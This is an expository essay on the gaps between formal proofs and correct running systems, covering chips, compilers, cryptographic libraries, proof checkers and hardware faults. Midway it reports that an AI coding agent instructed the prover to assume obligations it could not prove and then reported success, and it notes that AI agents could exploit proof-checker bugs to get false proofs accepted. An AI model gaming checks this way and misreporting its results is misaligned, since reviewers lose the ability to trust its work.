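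The specification for the rounding flag was also wrong, and the circuit had the same mistake. The engineers had taken parts of both from an earlier project. Intel had meant to change the behaviour for the new project, but neither the circuit nor the specification included the change, so they matched and the proof succeeded.

Kaivola and colleagues take comfort that no fault slipped through because of a failure in their methodology. This is fair if writing the specification doesn't count as part of the methodology. But they also report that much of their effort on the calculating circuits went into specifying what the microinstructions should do, and most of the misses came from this work. Architecture manuals could leave a detail undefined even though older software depended on one particular outcome, so deciding what a specification could safely leave open was their largest systematic problem.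 Even with these mistakes, the cluster had the best record on the chip, and verifying it cost about as much as testing it thoroughly would have.

### Two failures outside chips

Software and communication protocols have the same problem. Philipp, in *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), had AI coding agents write security software in SPARK, a programming language designed for proof, until an automatic prover accepted it. One of the programs was FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. It comes in several sizes, and one step packs the bits of a message into a list of numbers. The agent's code always packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. The code passed every check by the prover. It also passed the official test vectors (inputs published with their correct outputs) for the smallest size. Only the vectors for the larger sizes exposed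 the mistake.

This is better described as a correct proof of a narrow specification, though Philipp calls the specification wrong. For FrodoKEM, the prover had shown only that the program had no run-time errors, such as reading outside an array or overflowing a number. No such error occurs when the code packs two bits instead of three or four. For other programs in the collection, including the AES cipher, the prover did show that the code computed the right function.

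The Wi-Fi security standard WPA2 had a different kind of narrow specification. When a device joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. Researchers had proved this handshake secure, and it had remained unbroken for 14 years when Vanhoef and Piessens (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This resets the counters that keep encrypted messages distinct, and the attacker can exploit the resulting repetition. The earlier proofs covered properties such as the key's secrecy but did not model when a device installs the key, so their conclusions could be true even though the attack worked.

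Fixing the standard was also difficult. In *Release the Kraken* (2018), Vanhoef and Piessens found that an attacker could still force some keys to be reinstalled by combining the handshake with messages from a sleep mode. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* later presented the first model detailed enough to reveal the 2017 attacks. It included the sleep mode and let the attacker exploit repeated counters. The paper used the model to find the attacks when no countermeasures were applied and to prove the protocol secure with certain countermeasures. Formal proof could therefore have exposed the original flaw, but the standard runs to more than 3,000 pages, and the researchers who built the better model already knew what it had to include.

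### Can engineers check the specification?

Engineers can test a specification by comparing it with a *reference model*, a separate program that computes what the design should do, or with test vectors. These tests can catch some specification errors. Kaivola and colleagues think that an automatic comparison with the reference model used in simulation would probably have caught at least two of their three specification errors. Test vectors caught the FrodoKEM mistake.

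Engineers can also share one specification instead of each writing their own. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of Observational Correctness for the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor*, Ploix, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) did this for a small Microsoft processor that attaches limits to memory addresses, so that a program can reach only the memory it has been given. Microsoft had already written a complete specification of the instructions in a language that computers can run. Ploix and colleagues built a tool to translate it into a form their proof software could use, so they did not have to rewrite it by hand and risk adding mistakes.

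They found around 30 bugs, and several broke the memory protection. In one, the processor checked an address by comparing it with the top of the permitted region minus the size of the access. If the top was 0 and the access was 4 bytes, the subtraction wrapped round to 2³² − 4, close to the largest possible address, so the processor allowed accesses outside the region.

A shared specification can still be incomplete. This one left out the processor's debug mode and errors on the memory bus, so the proof assumed that neither occurred. It also left out how long operations take. Another group found that an attacker could in principle learn a little about the contents of memory by timing this processor, a weakness similar to the one Meltdown exploits in mainstream processors. Ploix and colleagues point out that a proof like theirs could not have found this weakness.

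Reference models have gaps too, as Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) show in *Verify the Verifier*. They used an AI model to insert 564 one-line bugs into four blocks of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, and ran the chip's own tests, which compare the design with a reference model. No test failed for 241 of the bugs. After the researchers excluded duplicates and bugs their tools could not handle, 68 of these remained that had altered the chip's behaviour during the tests. For 41 of the 68, they formally proved that the altered design violated a documented requirement that the original design met.

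In the block that produces timed pulses, for example, the test software skipped any pulse whose length differed from the expected one, so it never checked pulses whose length a bug had changed. The figures show that a design can agree with its reference model because nobody compared the behaviour that was wrong. They do not show how often real bugs escape, because the bugs were artificial and the researchers ran each test with only one set of random inputs.

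The same researchers also examined the four blocks without inserted bugs, and every discrepancy they found was a real contradiction between the documentation and the circuit. In one block, switching off a channel was documented to return its outputs to the inactive state, but the circuit kept the channel running if the pattern was unfinished. An engineer who finds such a contradiction knows that something is wrong, but not whether to correct the circuit or the document.

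Other recent comparisons have found errors both in processors and in the descriptions they are compared with. *VSpector* (2026) reports checking two processors against 5,685 rules drawn from written specifications and finding 73 bugs, 42 of them previously unknown. Many of the false alarms arose because the tool applied a rule too strictly, without a condition stated elsewhere. *InSPECtor* (2026) compares real hardware with the processor descriptions that security tools use to analyse programs, and traces the differences to 125 distinct errors. Chip designers do not build processors from those descriptions, but people had relied on them with little checking.

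A comparison helps only if its two sides are independent enough. The Core i7's circuit and specification matched on the rounding flag because both were derived from the same source. Philipp warns that an AI agent that writes both a program and its tests can build the same wrong assumption into both. In another of his programs, the agent swapped two inputs when calculating the session keys for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. The prover accepted everything and the opening handshake worked. The mistake appeared when the program exchanged its first encrypted packet with OpenSSH, which other people had written.

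People can also adjust the specification to suit the design. One of Philipp's agents could not prove some obligations, so it instructed the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer later noticed. In *After Cheap Discovery* (2026), Sistany expects companies facing release deadlines to do something similar by weakening a specification until the proof passes. He recommends reviewing changes to a specification as carefully as changes to the code.

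### Chip verification now

Parts of the industry now use proof routinely, but bugs still reach customers. According to *ISAAC* (2025), Intel and AMD have published more than 2,600 errata, or known faults, across their processor families. *Intel finds Hyper-Threading bug affecting multiple Core CPU generations* (Sozinov) describes a recent one, in which one thread can delay another running on the same core. *Intel Lists Hyper-Threading Bug in 12th to 14th Gen Core Chips* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Intel listed the fault in November 2026 and plans no fix, although a change to the computer's start-up software may reduce the effect. Neither article says whether Intel had formally verified the logic. Even if it had, a specification that covered only the results of instructions would have allowed the delay.

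The broadest figures come from a survey of engineers sponsored by Siemens, which sells verification tools. Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that only 5% of those working on custom chips said their first manufactured version was good enough for production, down from 14.4% two years earlier. The 2024 figure was already the lowest in two decades, and Verification Academy's *IC/ASIC Functional Verification Trend Report* (2024) found that the use of formal verification was growing.

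The fall does not show that proof fails, because the survey did not compare verified blocks with unverified ones. Siemens also says that no single cause explains it. Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) had 320 participants working on such chips, with an especially large share from processor and AI accelerator projects, which are among the hardest. In 2024 the organisers also changed how they recruited participants, so comparisons with earlier years are uncertain.

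Logic errors are still a major reason for remaking chips. According to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, engineers in an earlier round of the survey traced these errors to design mistakes, changed specifications and incorrect specifications. The 2026 participants also reported problems with firmware, power, timing and security. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) suggests that the hardest failures increasingly arise where these areas meet. Different teams may check their assumptions separately, and some assumptions may go unstated until the first chips arrive.

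## The unproved code that a verified program depends on

Verified software also has points where proved code meets unproved code, because a proof never covers everything a running program needs. Suppose a company proves that a function adds up any list of payments correctly, but unproved code reads the payments from a file. If one payment is written as 1,200 and the file reader stops at the comma, the function receives a 1 and the total comes out 1,199 too low, even though the proof and its specification are both correct.

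The *verification boundary* separates the code that proofs cover from the rest. The adding function is inside it and the file reader is outside. The trusted base is everything unproved that must be correct for a claim about the running system to hold, so it varies with the claim. The file reader doesn't matter if the company claims only that the function adds up whatever list it receives, but it is part of the trusted base if the company claims that the program prints the right total. These parts are called "trusted" because the claim relies on them, whether or not anyone has good reason to trust them.

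A trusted base usually includes the specification, the operating system and the hardware, which can itself fail. It also tends to include these parts:

| Part | What it does | What a mistake in it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| Glue code | Connects the proved code to the network, the disk and the user | The proved code receives something its proof assumed it never would |
| Parser | Turns a file or message into data | The proved code works correctly on the wrong data |
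| Compiler | Translates the program into processor instructions | The instructions differ from the program that people proved |
| Runtime | Supplies memory and basic operations while the program runs | Memory becomes corrupted underneath the proved code |
| Proof checker | Decides whether a proof is valid | People accept a false theorem |

### A compiler with a proof

Researchers have verified most of one of these parts, the compiler. CompCert translates programs in C, a language common in operating systems and safety-critical devices, into assembly code, the written form of processor instructions. Its proof covers a large subset of C and shows that the assembly code behaves as the C program should, provided that compilation succeeds and the program never does anything C leaves undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

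*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled the same program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differed from the rest, that compiler had probably translated the program incorrectly. The method works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith had to avoid 191 kinds of operation that the C standard leaves undefined and 52 kinds where it lets the compiler choose.

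In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently translated others wrongly. In CompCert, the first wrong translation involved the comparison −1 ≤ (1 && x). The right-hand side can only be 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true, but the translated program treated it as false. This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's front end, unproved code that prepared the C program for the proved part. In response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of this preparation.

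Two further bugs came from an incomplete description of the PowerPC processor. One of its instructions has room for only a 16-bit number, but the description omitted this limit, so CompCert sometimes produced a number that was too large. The assembler, the separate tool that turns assembly code into machine code, rejected these instructions, so no wrong program resulted.

Csmith's designers aimed it mainly at the middle of a compiler, which rearranges a program to make it run faster. They found bugs in this part of every other compiler they tested but none in CompCert's, which is covered by proofs. By early 2011 they had run tests on CompCert's development version for about six years of processor time without finding a wrong translation. This is unusually good evidence that proof prevents bugs, because the same tests ran on proved and unproved compilers. However, the tests did not cover floating-point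 arithmetic, text handling or recursion, which Csmith could not generate at that time.

A decade later, in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined the rest of CompCert and two variants part by part. They found no problems in the proved code. Most of the bugs were in the last step, where unproved code expands some instructions and prints the result as text. In one variant, this code printed "and" instead of "nand", which gives the opposite result. The compiler rarely chose that instruction, so the mistake went unnoticed until someone tested the compiler with randomly generated programs. Another mistake, in the code for copying blocks of memory, made the compiler produce incorrect programs for four kinds of processor without warning.

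Some mistakes at the boundary were harmless only by luck. The unproved code expanded certain instructions using spare registers (small stores inside the processor) for intermediate values, but the description that the proofs relied on did not list all of these registers as overwritten. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in them, so its output was right. If a developer had added an optimisation that kept a value there, they could have proved it correct and the compiler would still have produced wrong programs.

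Unproved code need not add to the trusted base if proved code checks its output. CompCert uses an unproved program to decide which values to keep in which registers, and other code then checks the answer. If that check is proved, a bad answer makes the compiler stop instead of producing a wrong program.

Academic researchers had put much effort into the tool that turns CompCert's proved code into a runnable program, and into the axioms that link the proved code to outside code, but Monniaux and Boulmé found no bugs from either. The printing code mainly needed systematic tests.

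### Three verified distributed systems

A compiler reads one file and writes another, but a server also has to cope with a network that loses or repeats messages and a disk that may stop halfway through a write. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, that keep copies of the same data on several servers. The servers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right. The developers of all three systems had proved that their code followed its protocol.

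The team read the code and specifications, repeated and reordered network messages, made disk operations fail, and checked whether a bug in one system also existed in the others. They also looked for bugs that people had reported in unverified systems. They found 16 bugs:

| Place | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interface code | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
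| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Specifications | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Protocols | 0 | |

The search for protocol bugs took more than eight months. The interface code in each system was typically only a few hundred lines long, and many of its bugs came from wrong assumptions about the operating system. For example, Verdi's developers assumed that one call to the network would return a client's whole request, but a request can arrive in pieces, and the server crashed when it tried to decode the first piece before the rest had arrived.

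Two mistakes caused the build tool to accept any program, including one that asserted a falsehood. IronFleet's download included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed whenever it started. The build tool then read only the first message in the output, which listed no errors, and stopped before the message about the crash.

Two of the 16 bugs could arguably be classified differently. One was in Verdi, where a server that had fallen behind could ask the leading server for the requests it had missed. The function that listed them, which a tool had generated from proved code, called itself once for each request. Each call used some memory, so with more than 500,000 requests the leader ran out of memory and crashed. Fonseca and colleagues count this as an interface bug. It could also be called a failure of verified code with a narrow specification, because the proof established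 that the function computes the right list but did not cover how much memory it needs.

The other arguable case is IronFleet's specification. The researchers changed seven lines so that the server no longer discarded repeated requests, and the altered server still passed verification. IronFleet's developers confirmed this but denied that it was a bug. They had never understood their guarantee to cover repeated requests, and the server they shipped did discard them.

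For comparison, the team sorted 555 bug reports from one year of four widely used unverified systems. Twelve concerned the protocol, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. But the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still meaningful, given how long the team looked for them. The reports also show that a protocol proof covers little of a product, since only about 2% concerned the protocol, while 390 concerned storage and management tools.

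### A compression program proved by AI agents

lean-zip, a program for compressing files, came from ten AI agents, which wrote and proved it on their own in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. One of its main theorems is that if you compress any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompress the result, you get the original back.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 test in which an AI model, Claude, searched for bugs in the verified program lean-zip. The blogger first removed the theorems and documentation, in case signs that the program was verified made Claude stop early. Claude ran 16 *fuzzers*, programs that feed in many altered files and check for errors, for about 19 hours. The 105,823,818 runs found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but they led to the discovery of two bugs in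 code that the proofs did not cover.

One fault was in the Lean runtime, which every Lean program relies on. When a program requests memory, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own use. If the requested size is close to the largest number the computer can hold, the sum wraps round to a small number, and the runtime reserves far too little space. Data can then overrun that space and corrupt whatever is next to it. All versions of Lean 4 up to that point had this fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when the blogger updated his post.

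The other bug was in the unproved code that opens zip archives. The code didn't check the size that an archive listed for its contents, so a tiny file with a listed size of exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The test cannot separate the effect of the proofs from that of the language, because the blogger did not attack an unproved Lean program for comparison. The fuzzers mainly looked for crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. Lean prevents most memory errors even in unproved code, and Claude gave the credit to the language.

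### The dispute over libcrux

In all these cases people agreed fairly well about which code the proofs covered. With libcrux, a library of encryption routines from the company Cryspen, they did not. On 5 February 2026 the auditing firm Symbolic Software began publishing faults in it and in a related library, hpke-rs. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) set these faults against Cryspen's marketing, which called libcrux formally verified and promised "the highest level of assurance". (Symbolic Software's posts refer to Cryspen as CE Labs.)

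A week later Karthikeyan Bhargavan of Cryspen replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He agreed that verified libraries can have bugs and listed what his own depend on, including the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools. He acknowledged two recent bugs, one in fallback code he had written himself and one in an unverified wrapper, but maintained that "no bugs have been found in the verified code".

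Symbolic Software's response, *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code*, describes three faults in the library's proofs and specifications. All three concern ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on encryption keys, which is meant to withstand attacks by quantum computers.

One was a rounding mistake. To round a division to the nearest whole number, you can add half the divisor first and then drop the fraction. ML-KEM compresses numbers by dividing by 3,329, and half of that, rounded down, is 1,664. It decompresses them by dividing by a power of two. The specification added 1,664 in both cases. With a divisor of 2, it should have added 1:

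correct: (0 × 3,329 + 1) ÷ 2, which gives 0

specification: (0 × 3,329 + 1,664) ÷ 2, which gives 832

Another fault was a missing step in the specification of encryption, which made the specification add two quantities in incompatible forms. In both cases the program did the calculation correctly, so an attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mismatch. The proof tool did not detect it because the developers had told the tool to *admit* the relevant module, which means to accept its claims without checking them.

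The third fault was a false lemma, an intermediate statement used in a larger proof. It stated that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, always fit in a single bit. Someone had apparently copied it from the one-bit case. The standard settings accepted slow modules, including this one, without checking their proofs, although a status page listed the module as fully verified. Bhargavan had written that Cryspen reverifies all the code before accepting any change. Symbolic Software searched the code repository and found no automatic run that turned on checking for slow modules.

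In March, Symbolic Software's *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026) extended the criticism to Cryspen's software for TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. By April, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026) reported a total of sixteen vulnerabilities across six projects. The accompanying paper, Kobeissi's *Verification Facade* (2026), examined the tool that translates Cryspen's programs into a form suitable for proof, and argued that the tool's checks cover less than they seem to.

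*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026, last revised in June) gives the fullest account of the two original libraries. It lists thirteen vulnerabilities, nine of them in unverified code. One of the nine, a mistake in the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in part of the messaging service Signal. Another allowed a message counter to wrap round and repeat, which is much the same danger as in the attacks on WPA2. The other four vulnerabilities were in specifications and proofs, and include the three ML-KEM faults and a wrong specification of multiplication in ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures.

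Cryspen's Bhargavan conceded to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", according to flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a blog post firmly on Kobeissi's side. He was referring to how the company announced the faults, not whether they affected verified code.

Much of the disagreement is about what "verified code" means. If it means running code with a completed proof, the three ML-KEM faults do not refute Bhargavan, because the program was correct where the specifications had errors, and the false lemma was in a proof that was not checked under the standard settings. Kobeissi is right if the term covers everything that Cryspen's documentation listed as verified. His reading matters more to customers, who have only the documentation to go by and get no assurance from an admitted proof, even if the code turns out to be correct.

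Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified encryption library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented the scope of their proofs and ran them automatically. A project can therefore avoid much of the problem without proving anything more, by publishing an accurate account of what its proofs cover and rerunning every proof after each change.

### What the proofs changed

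In these projects, most of the bugs that could affect a running program were in the unproved code or where it met the proved code. This is because the proofs removed most of the bugs from the code they covered, not because they introduced bugs elsewhere. Unverified compilers and servers also have bugs in their parsers and glue code.

The size of the reduction is harder to determine. Monniaux and Boulmé put the number of bugs in CompCert's releases "many orders of magnitude" below that of ordinary compilers. Part of the gap must exist because ordinary compilers do more and have many more users to report bugs. But the Csmith tests, which put the same kinds of program through all the compilers, also suggest that CompCert has fewer bugs.

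Bhargavan gives similar evidence from HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It consists of 135,000 lines of C and assembly code generated from proved code, plus 1,800 lines of unproved C. In nine years its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unproved C, for instance in code for a kind of processor the developers had not tested. Bhargavan is describing his own project, but many outsiders have reviewed and tested the code.

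Fonseca and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. A single mistake can cause a failure in unproved code, whereas proved code can violate its specified property only if a second mistake, in the specification or the tools, hides the programmer's. This does happen, as Intel found when a circuit and its specification inherited the same error, but much less often than a single mistake.

Knowing which code is unproved also helps testers decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues wrote tests only for the interface code, the specifications and the tools, and these detected 13 of the 16 bugs in their study. But even a small amount of unproved code can cause failures. The byte-order mistake in libcrux was outside the proofs, and it prevented messages from being decrypted.

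### When the proof checker is wrong

All these proofs depend on the program that checks them. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq (the one used for CompCert) limit this dependence to a small program called the *kernel*, which rechecks every step of a proof, however people or software built it. If a bug in the software that builds proofs produces an invalid one, the kernel should reject it, so only the kernel needs to be correct.

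Kernels have bugs as well. Monniaux and Boulmé cite a count of about one critical bug a year in Coq. They think it very unlikely that one of these has affected CompCert. A developer would have to trigger the bug by accident, in code that looks normal enough to pass inspection, and the resulting wrong optimisation would have to apply too rarely for tests to detect.

Someone who sets out to exploit such a bug has a much easier task. On 25 July 2026 a project appeared that claimed to disprove the Collatz conjecture in Lean. The conjecture is that you will always reach 1 if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. The disproof was forged using a flaw in Lean's kernel. Brossard (2026) explains in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* that the flaw let a specially written program obtain a proof of any statement, including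 0 = 1. From 0 = 1, you can derive any other conclusion by ordinary logic. For example, multiplying both sides by 5 gives 0 = 5.

Lean normally lists the unproved assumptions behind a theorem, but it listed none for the forged proof. Nanoda, an independently written checker, also accepted the forgery. A user traced the flaw on 28 July, and Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, submitted a fix the same day. The next day's test version of Lean included the fix, but no stable release did when Brossard wrote on 2 August.

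A flaw revealed in September was outside the kernel. Lean can prove some statements by running a compiled program and accepting its result, which is much faster than having the kernel work through every step. For one text-handling function, the compiled code and the logical definition gave different results for an extreme input. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* used this contradiction to "prove" the theorem in a few lines, while the genuine proof that Anthropic has had Lean check is 13 million lines long.

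This time the trick was visible in Lean's list of assumptions, which included an extra axiom for the compiled answer. The Lean team merged a fix for the memory error behind the flaw about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

Neither flaw is a reason to doubt ordinary machine-checked theorems. Both false proofs had to be constructed deliberately, and someone trying to prove something true is unlikely to produce one by accident. The risk is greater when the proof comes from a source with an incentive to cheat, which could include an AI agent trained to get proofs accepted. De Moura said of the July flaw, "This is going to keep happening", because AI systems are good at exploiting such bugs. The compiled shortcut is also used in serious work. Philipp (2026) notes in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* that part of a recent verification of Microsoft's encryption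 code depends on it.

Many verification tools have no small kernel. They turn the question of whether code is correct into a logical formula and pass it to a large program called a *solver*, which checks whether anything can satisfy it. If the formula describes a violation of the specification and the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the tool reports that the code is correct. Nobody can confirm that result by looking at it. Philipp's AI agents tested such programs against independent ones and found defects in five solvers and three proof checkers, including wrong results of "unsatisfiable". He reported most of the defects on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers of the solver clasp had fixed both defects in it, and the maintainers of another solver, z3, had closed all three reports about it, two of them with a fix.

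Philipp's remedy is to make the solver show its reasoning. Suppose it claims that no values of x and y satisfy all four of these conditions:

1. x or y is true
2. x is true or y is false
3. x is false or y is true
4. x is false or y is false

The solver must then supply a *certificate*, a list of steps with hints. The first step is "x is true, by conditions 1 and 2". If x were false, condition 1 would make y true, and condition 2 would fail. The next step is "contradiction, by conditions 3 and 4". With x true, condition 3 makes y true, and condition 4 fails. The checker can follow the hints without searching, so it can be small enough to prove correct, and the solver no longer needs to be part of the trusted base.

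In an early version of Philipp's checker, someone could swap the commands that report acceptance and rejection, and the program would still pass verification. It would then print "verified" for every proof it rejected. He extended the proof to cover the choice between the two commands, but the few lines that print the message are still unproved.

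## The difference between the mathematical model and the running machine

Even if the specification is right, the proof checker works and no unproved code interferes, the theorem is still about a mathematical model of the machine. The usual models omit the fact that the physical machine takes time, draws current, heats up and wears out. A model of a processor typically consists of the values in its registers and memory, plus a rule for how each instruction changes them. A model of a neural network typically treats the weights and activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them.

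This gap is different from a wrong specification. If an engineer leaves the carry-in out of the adder's specification, they can correct the mistake using terms that the model already has. But if another part of the machine reads the result of 3 + 1 too early and gets 2, the equation has no term for time, so the engineer has to add time to the model before they can describe the error. A particular machine may also not match the model. In the model, 2 × 3 is always 6, but a defective chip may return 5.

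### Spectre and Meltdown

In 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that extracted secrets from processors whose results were all correct. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) explains the design feature behind them. A value can take several hundred clock cycles to arrive from main memory. If the program's next step depends on that value, the processor saves a checkpoint, predicts which way the program will go and carries on instead of waiting. This technique is called *speculative execution*. If the prediction was right, the processor keeps the results. Otherwise it restores the checkpoint, which leaves the registers and memory as if it had waited. Designers had therefore assumed that wrong predictions were harmless to security.

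Restoring the checkpoint does not restore the *cache*, a small, fast memory that holds copies of recently used data. Suppose the processor, during a wrong prediction, reads location A if a secret bit is 0 and location B if it is 1. It discards the result, but a copy of A or B stays in the cache, and reading from the cache is faster than reading from main memory. Someone who can time later reads can work out which location the processor read, which reveals the bit.

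Kocher and colleagues demonstrated Spectre on Intel and AMD processors and on ARM-based phone chips. In one test, a JavaScript program read data from the memory of the browser running it. Meltdown relied on another weakness in Intel processors. Instructions executed out of order could read memory reserved for the operating system before the processor blocked the access.

Attackers could read data in this way but could not change it, so a proof that such a chip carries out every instruction correctly could still be true. The specification was arguably narrow, since it did not require secrecy, but engineers cannot state that requirement in a model that contains only registers and memory. Attackers infer the secret from how long operations take, which the model leaves out.

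The gap also affected software. Kocher and colleagues point out that many protections, including programs that come with proofs of their own safety, assume that the processor carries out their checks faithfully. Hiding changes to the cache would not be enough to stop leaks, because a wrong prediction can also keep the multiplier or the memory bus busy and delay later work. The researchers concluded that chip designers and programmers needed a shared, explicit statement of what a processor may reveal.

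### Adding time to the model

*Granite* (Lau, Erbsen and Chlipala, 2026) proves a small processor correct against a statement of this kind, called a *leakage contract*. For each instruction, the contract specifies the result and which information is allowed to affect timing. For example, the timing of an addition must not depend on its inputs, while the timing of a memory read may depend on the address but not on the value stored there.

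Multiplication shows why the contract needs such detail. Some multipliers finish in one cycle if either number is 0 and take longer otherwise, so their timing reveals whether either was 0. Banning this shortcut would rule out a useful design, but allowing timing to vary freely would let a chip reveal the numbers themselves. The contract permits the timing to depend on whether either number is 0, and on nothing else about them. Programmers then know not to let a secret determine whether a multiplication involves a 0.

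The security theorem compares runs of the same program with different secrets:

same permitted leakage ⇒ same observable timing in every clock cycle

Lau and colleagues proved a limit on what the processor's timing can reveal about secrets by comparing the processor with an imaginary copy that never receives them. When the real processor multiplies 6 by 7, the copy receives only the fact that neither number is 0, and multiplies two non-zero dummy numbers instead. If the copy's timing matches the real processor's in every cycle, for every program and input, the timing cannot depend on anything about the secrets beyond what the copy receives. The proof rules out Spectre and Meltdown, though it mentions neither, along with undiscovered attacks that use the same kind of timing.

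The attempt also exposed a mistake in the contract. When an outside device interrupts a program, the processor jumps to an address held in a special register. That address affects which instructions run next, and so what an observer can see, but the first version of the contract didn't list it as something that could leak. The researchers could not complete the proof until they added it. Earlier work on proving software secure had also left it out, because nobody had to consider it when reasoning about instructions alone.

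Granite has a trusted base too. It includes the kernel of Rocq (the proof assistant formerly called Coq), a 200-line program that prints the design in a standard hardware language, the definition of what an attacker can observe, and the models of memory and the outside world. People also have to trust the contract, which is about 700 lines long, unless they combine the processor proof with a proof about a particular program. Lau and colleagues did this for a program that uses the Salsa20 cipher, proving directly that the program's secrets do not affect the processor's timing. That result would hold even if the contract were badly written.

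The proof does not cover power consumption, radio emissions, timing differences within a clock cycle or attackers with physical access. The processor is also much simpler than those Spectre affected. It has a single core and runs only part of the RISC-V instruction set. The researchers confirmed that standard tools can turn the design into a circuit for a programmable chip, but they had not tested it as part of a complete system.

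### When the hardware breaks the model

In Granite's model of memory, as in most, a location keeps its value until something writes to it. Real memory chips store each bit as an electrical charge close to its neighbours. Repeatedly accessing one row of memory can disturb the charge in nearby rows and flip bits there, an effect known as *Rowhammer*. Kocher and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Kim, Daly and others as an example of software altering physical memory this way. A proof that one program never writes to another's memory doesn't rule out these flips, because the program can cause them without issuing such a write.

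Processors can also compute wrong results. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024) quotes an example of a processor that returns 5 for 2 × 3 under certain conditions and records no error. In 2021 Hochschild and colleagues at Google drew attention to such cores, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reported that Facebook had found hundreds of processors with the problem. The same chips repeated their errors, so random radiation was not the explanation.

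Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) give figures from Google's data centres in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*. They estimate that about one chip in 1,000 can silently produce wrong results because of manufacturing defects that factory tests missed. In tests of known faulty processors, the median rate was about one wrong result every 1,200 hours, and the rate was similar for faulty AI accelerators running training jobs.

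A proof of the design does not cover these failures, because a defective chip does not match the design. The failures are hard to reproduce, since they depend on the chip's voltage, frequency, temperature and internal state. Google sent some defective chips back to their manufacturers, who could not reproduce the fault in 36% of them. Another 29% failed tests that they had passed when new. Google had chosen these chips because they looked interesting, so the percentages do not describe defective chips in general.

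Since the problem is in individual chips, one remedy is to check the results while the chips are running. *On the Vulnerability of FHE Computation to Silent Data Corruption* (2026) describes checksums for matrix multiplication, the main operation in a neural network. Suppose a chip has to compute these two sums:

1 × 5 + 2 × 6 = 17

3 × 5 + 4 × 6 = 39

The program computes the checksum by adding the multipliers first. Since 1 + 3 = 4 and 2 + 4 = 6, the two answers should add up to 4 × 5 + 6 × 6 = 56, and they do. If a defective chip returns 16 instead of 17 for the first sum, the total is 55 and the program can reject the result. With floating-point numbers, the comparison needs some tolerance because even a chip without defects rounds.

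### Neural networks and rounding

Exact arithmetic gives the same total in any order, but floating-point arithmetic may not. A 32-bit floating-point number can hold 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but the next number it can hold is 16,777,218. If you add 1 to 16,777,216, the computer rounds the result back down to 16,777,216. The order therefore matters when you add the three numbers 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216:

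| Order of calculation | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 | 0 | 1 |
| (16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 64-bit format gets both right because it has room for 16,777,217, but it has the same problem with larger numbers, starting at 2⁵³.

This affects proofs about image classifiers. Researchers call a classifier *robust* at a particular image if small changes to the image cannot change its label. For an image x and a limit ε, a program called a verifier tries to prove:

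for every image x′ whose pixels each differ from those of x by at most ε, label(x′) = label(x)

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found images that contradicted a verifier's results. They trained one network on handwritten digits and another on small colour photographs. They darkened each image until the verifier could only just declare the network robust, which meant that for some altered version within the permitted range of changes, the correct label led by less than a typical rounding error. They then made tiny random changes near that version to look for an image that the network mislabelled. They tried 32 images from each collection on five implementations of the network's arithmetic, and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. One implementation, which was faster but rounded less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes.

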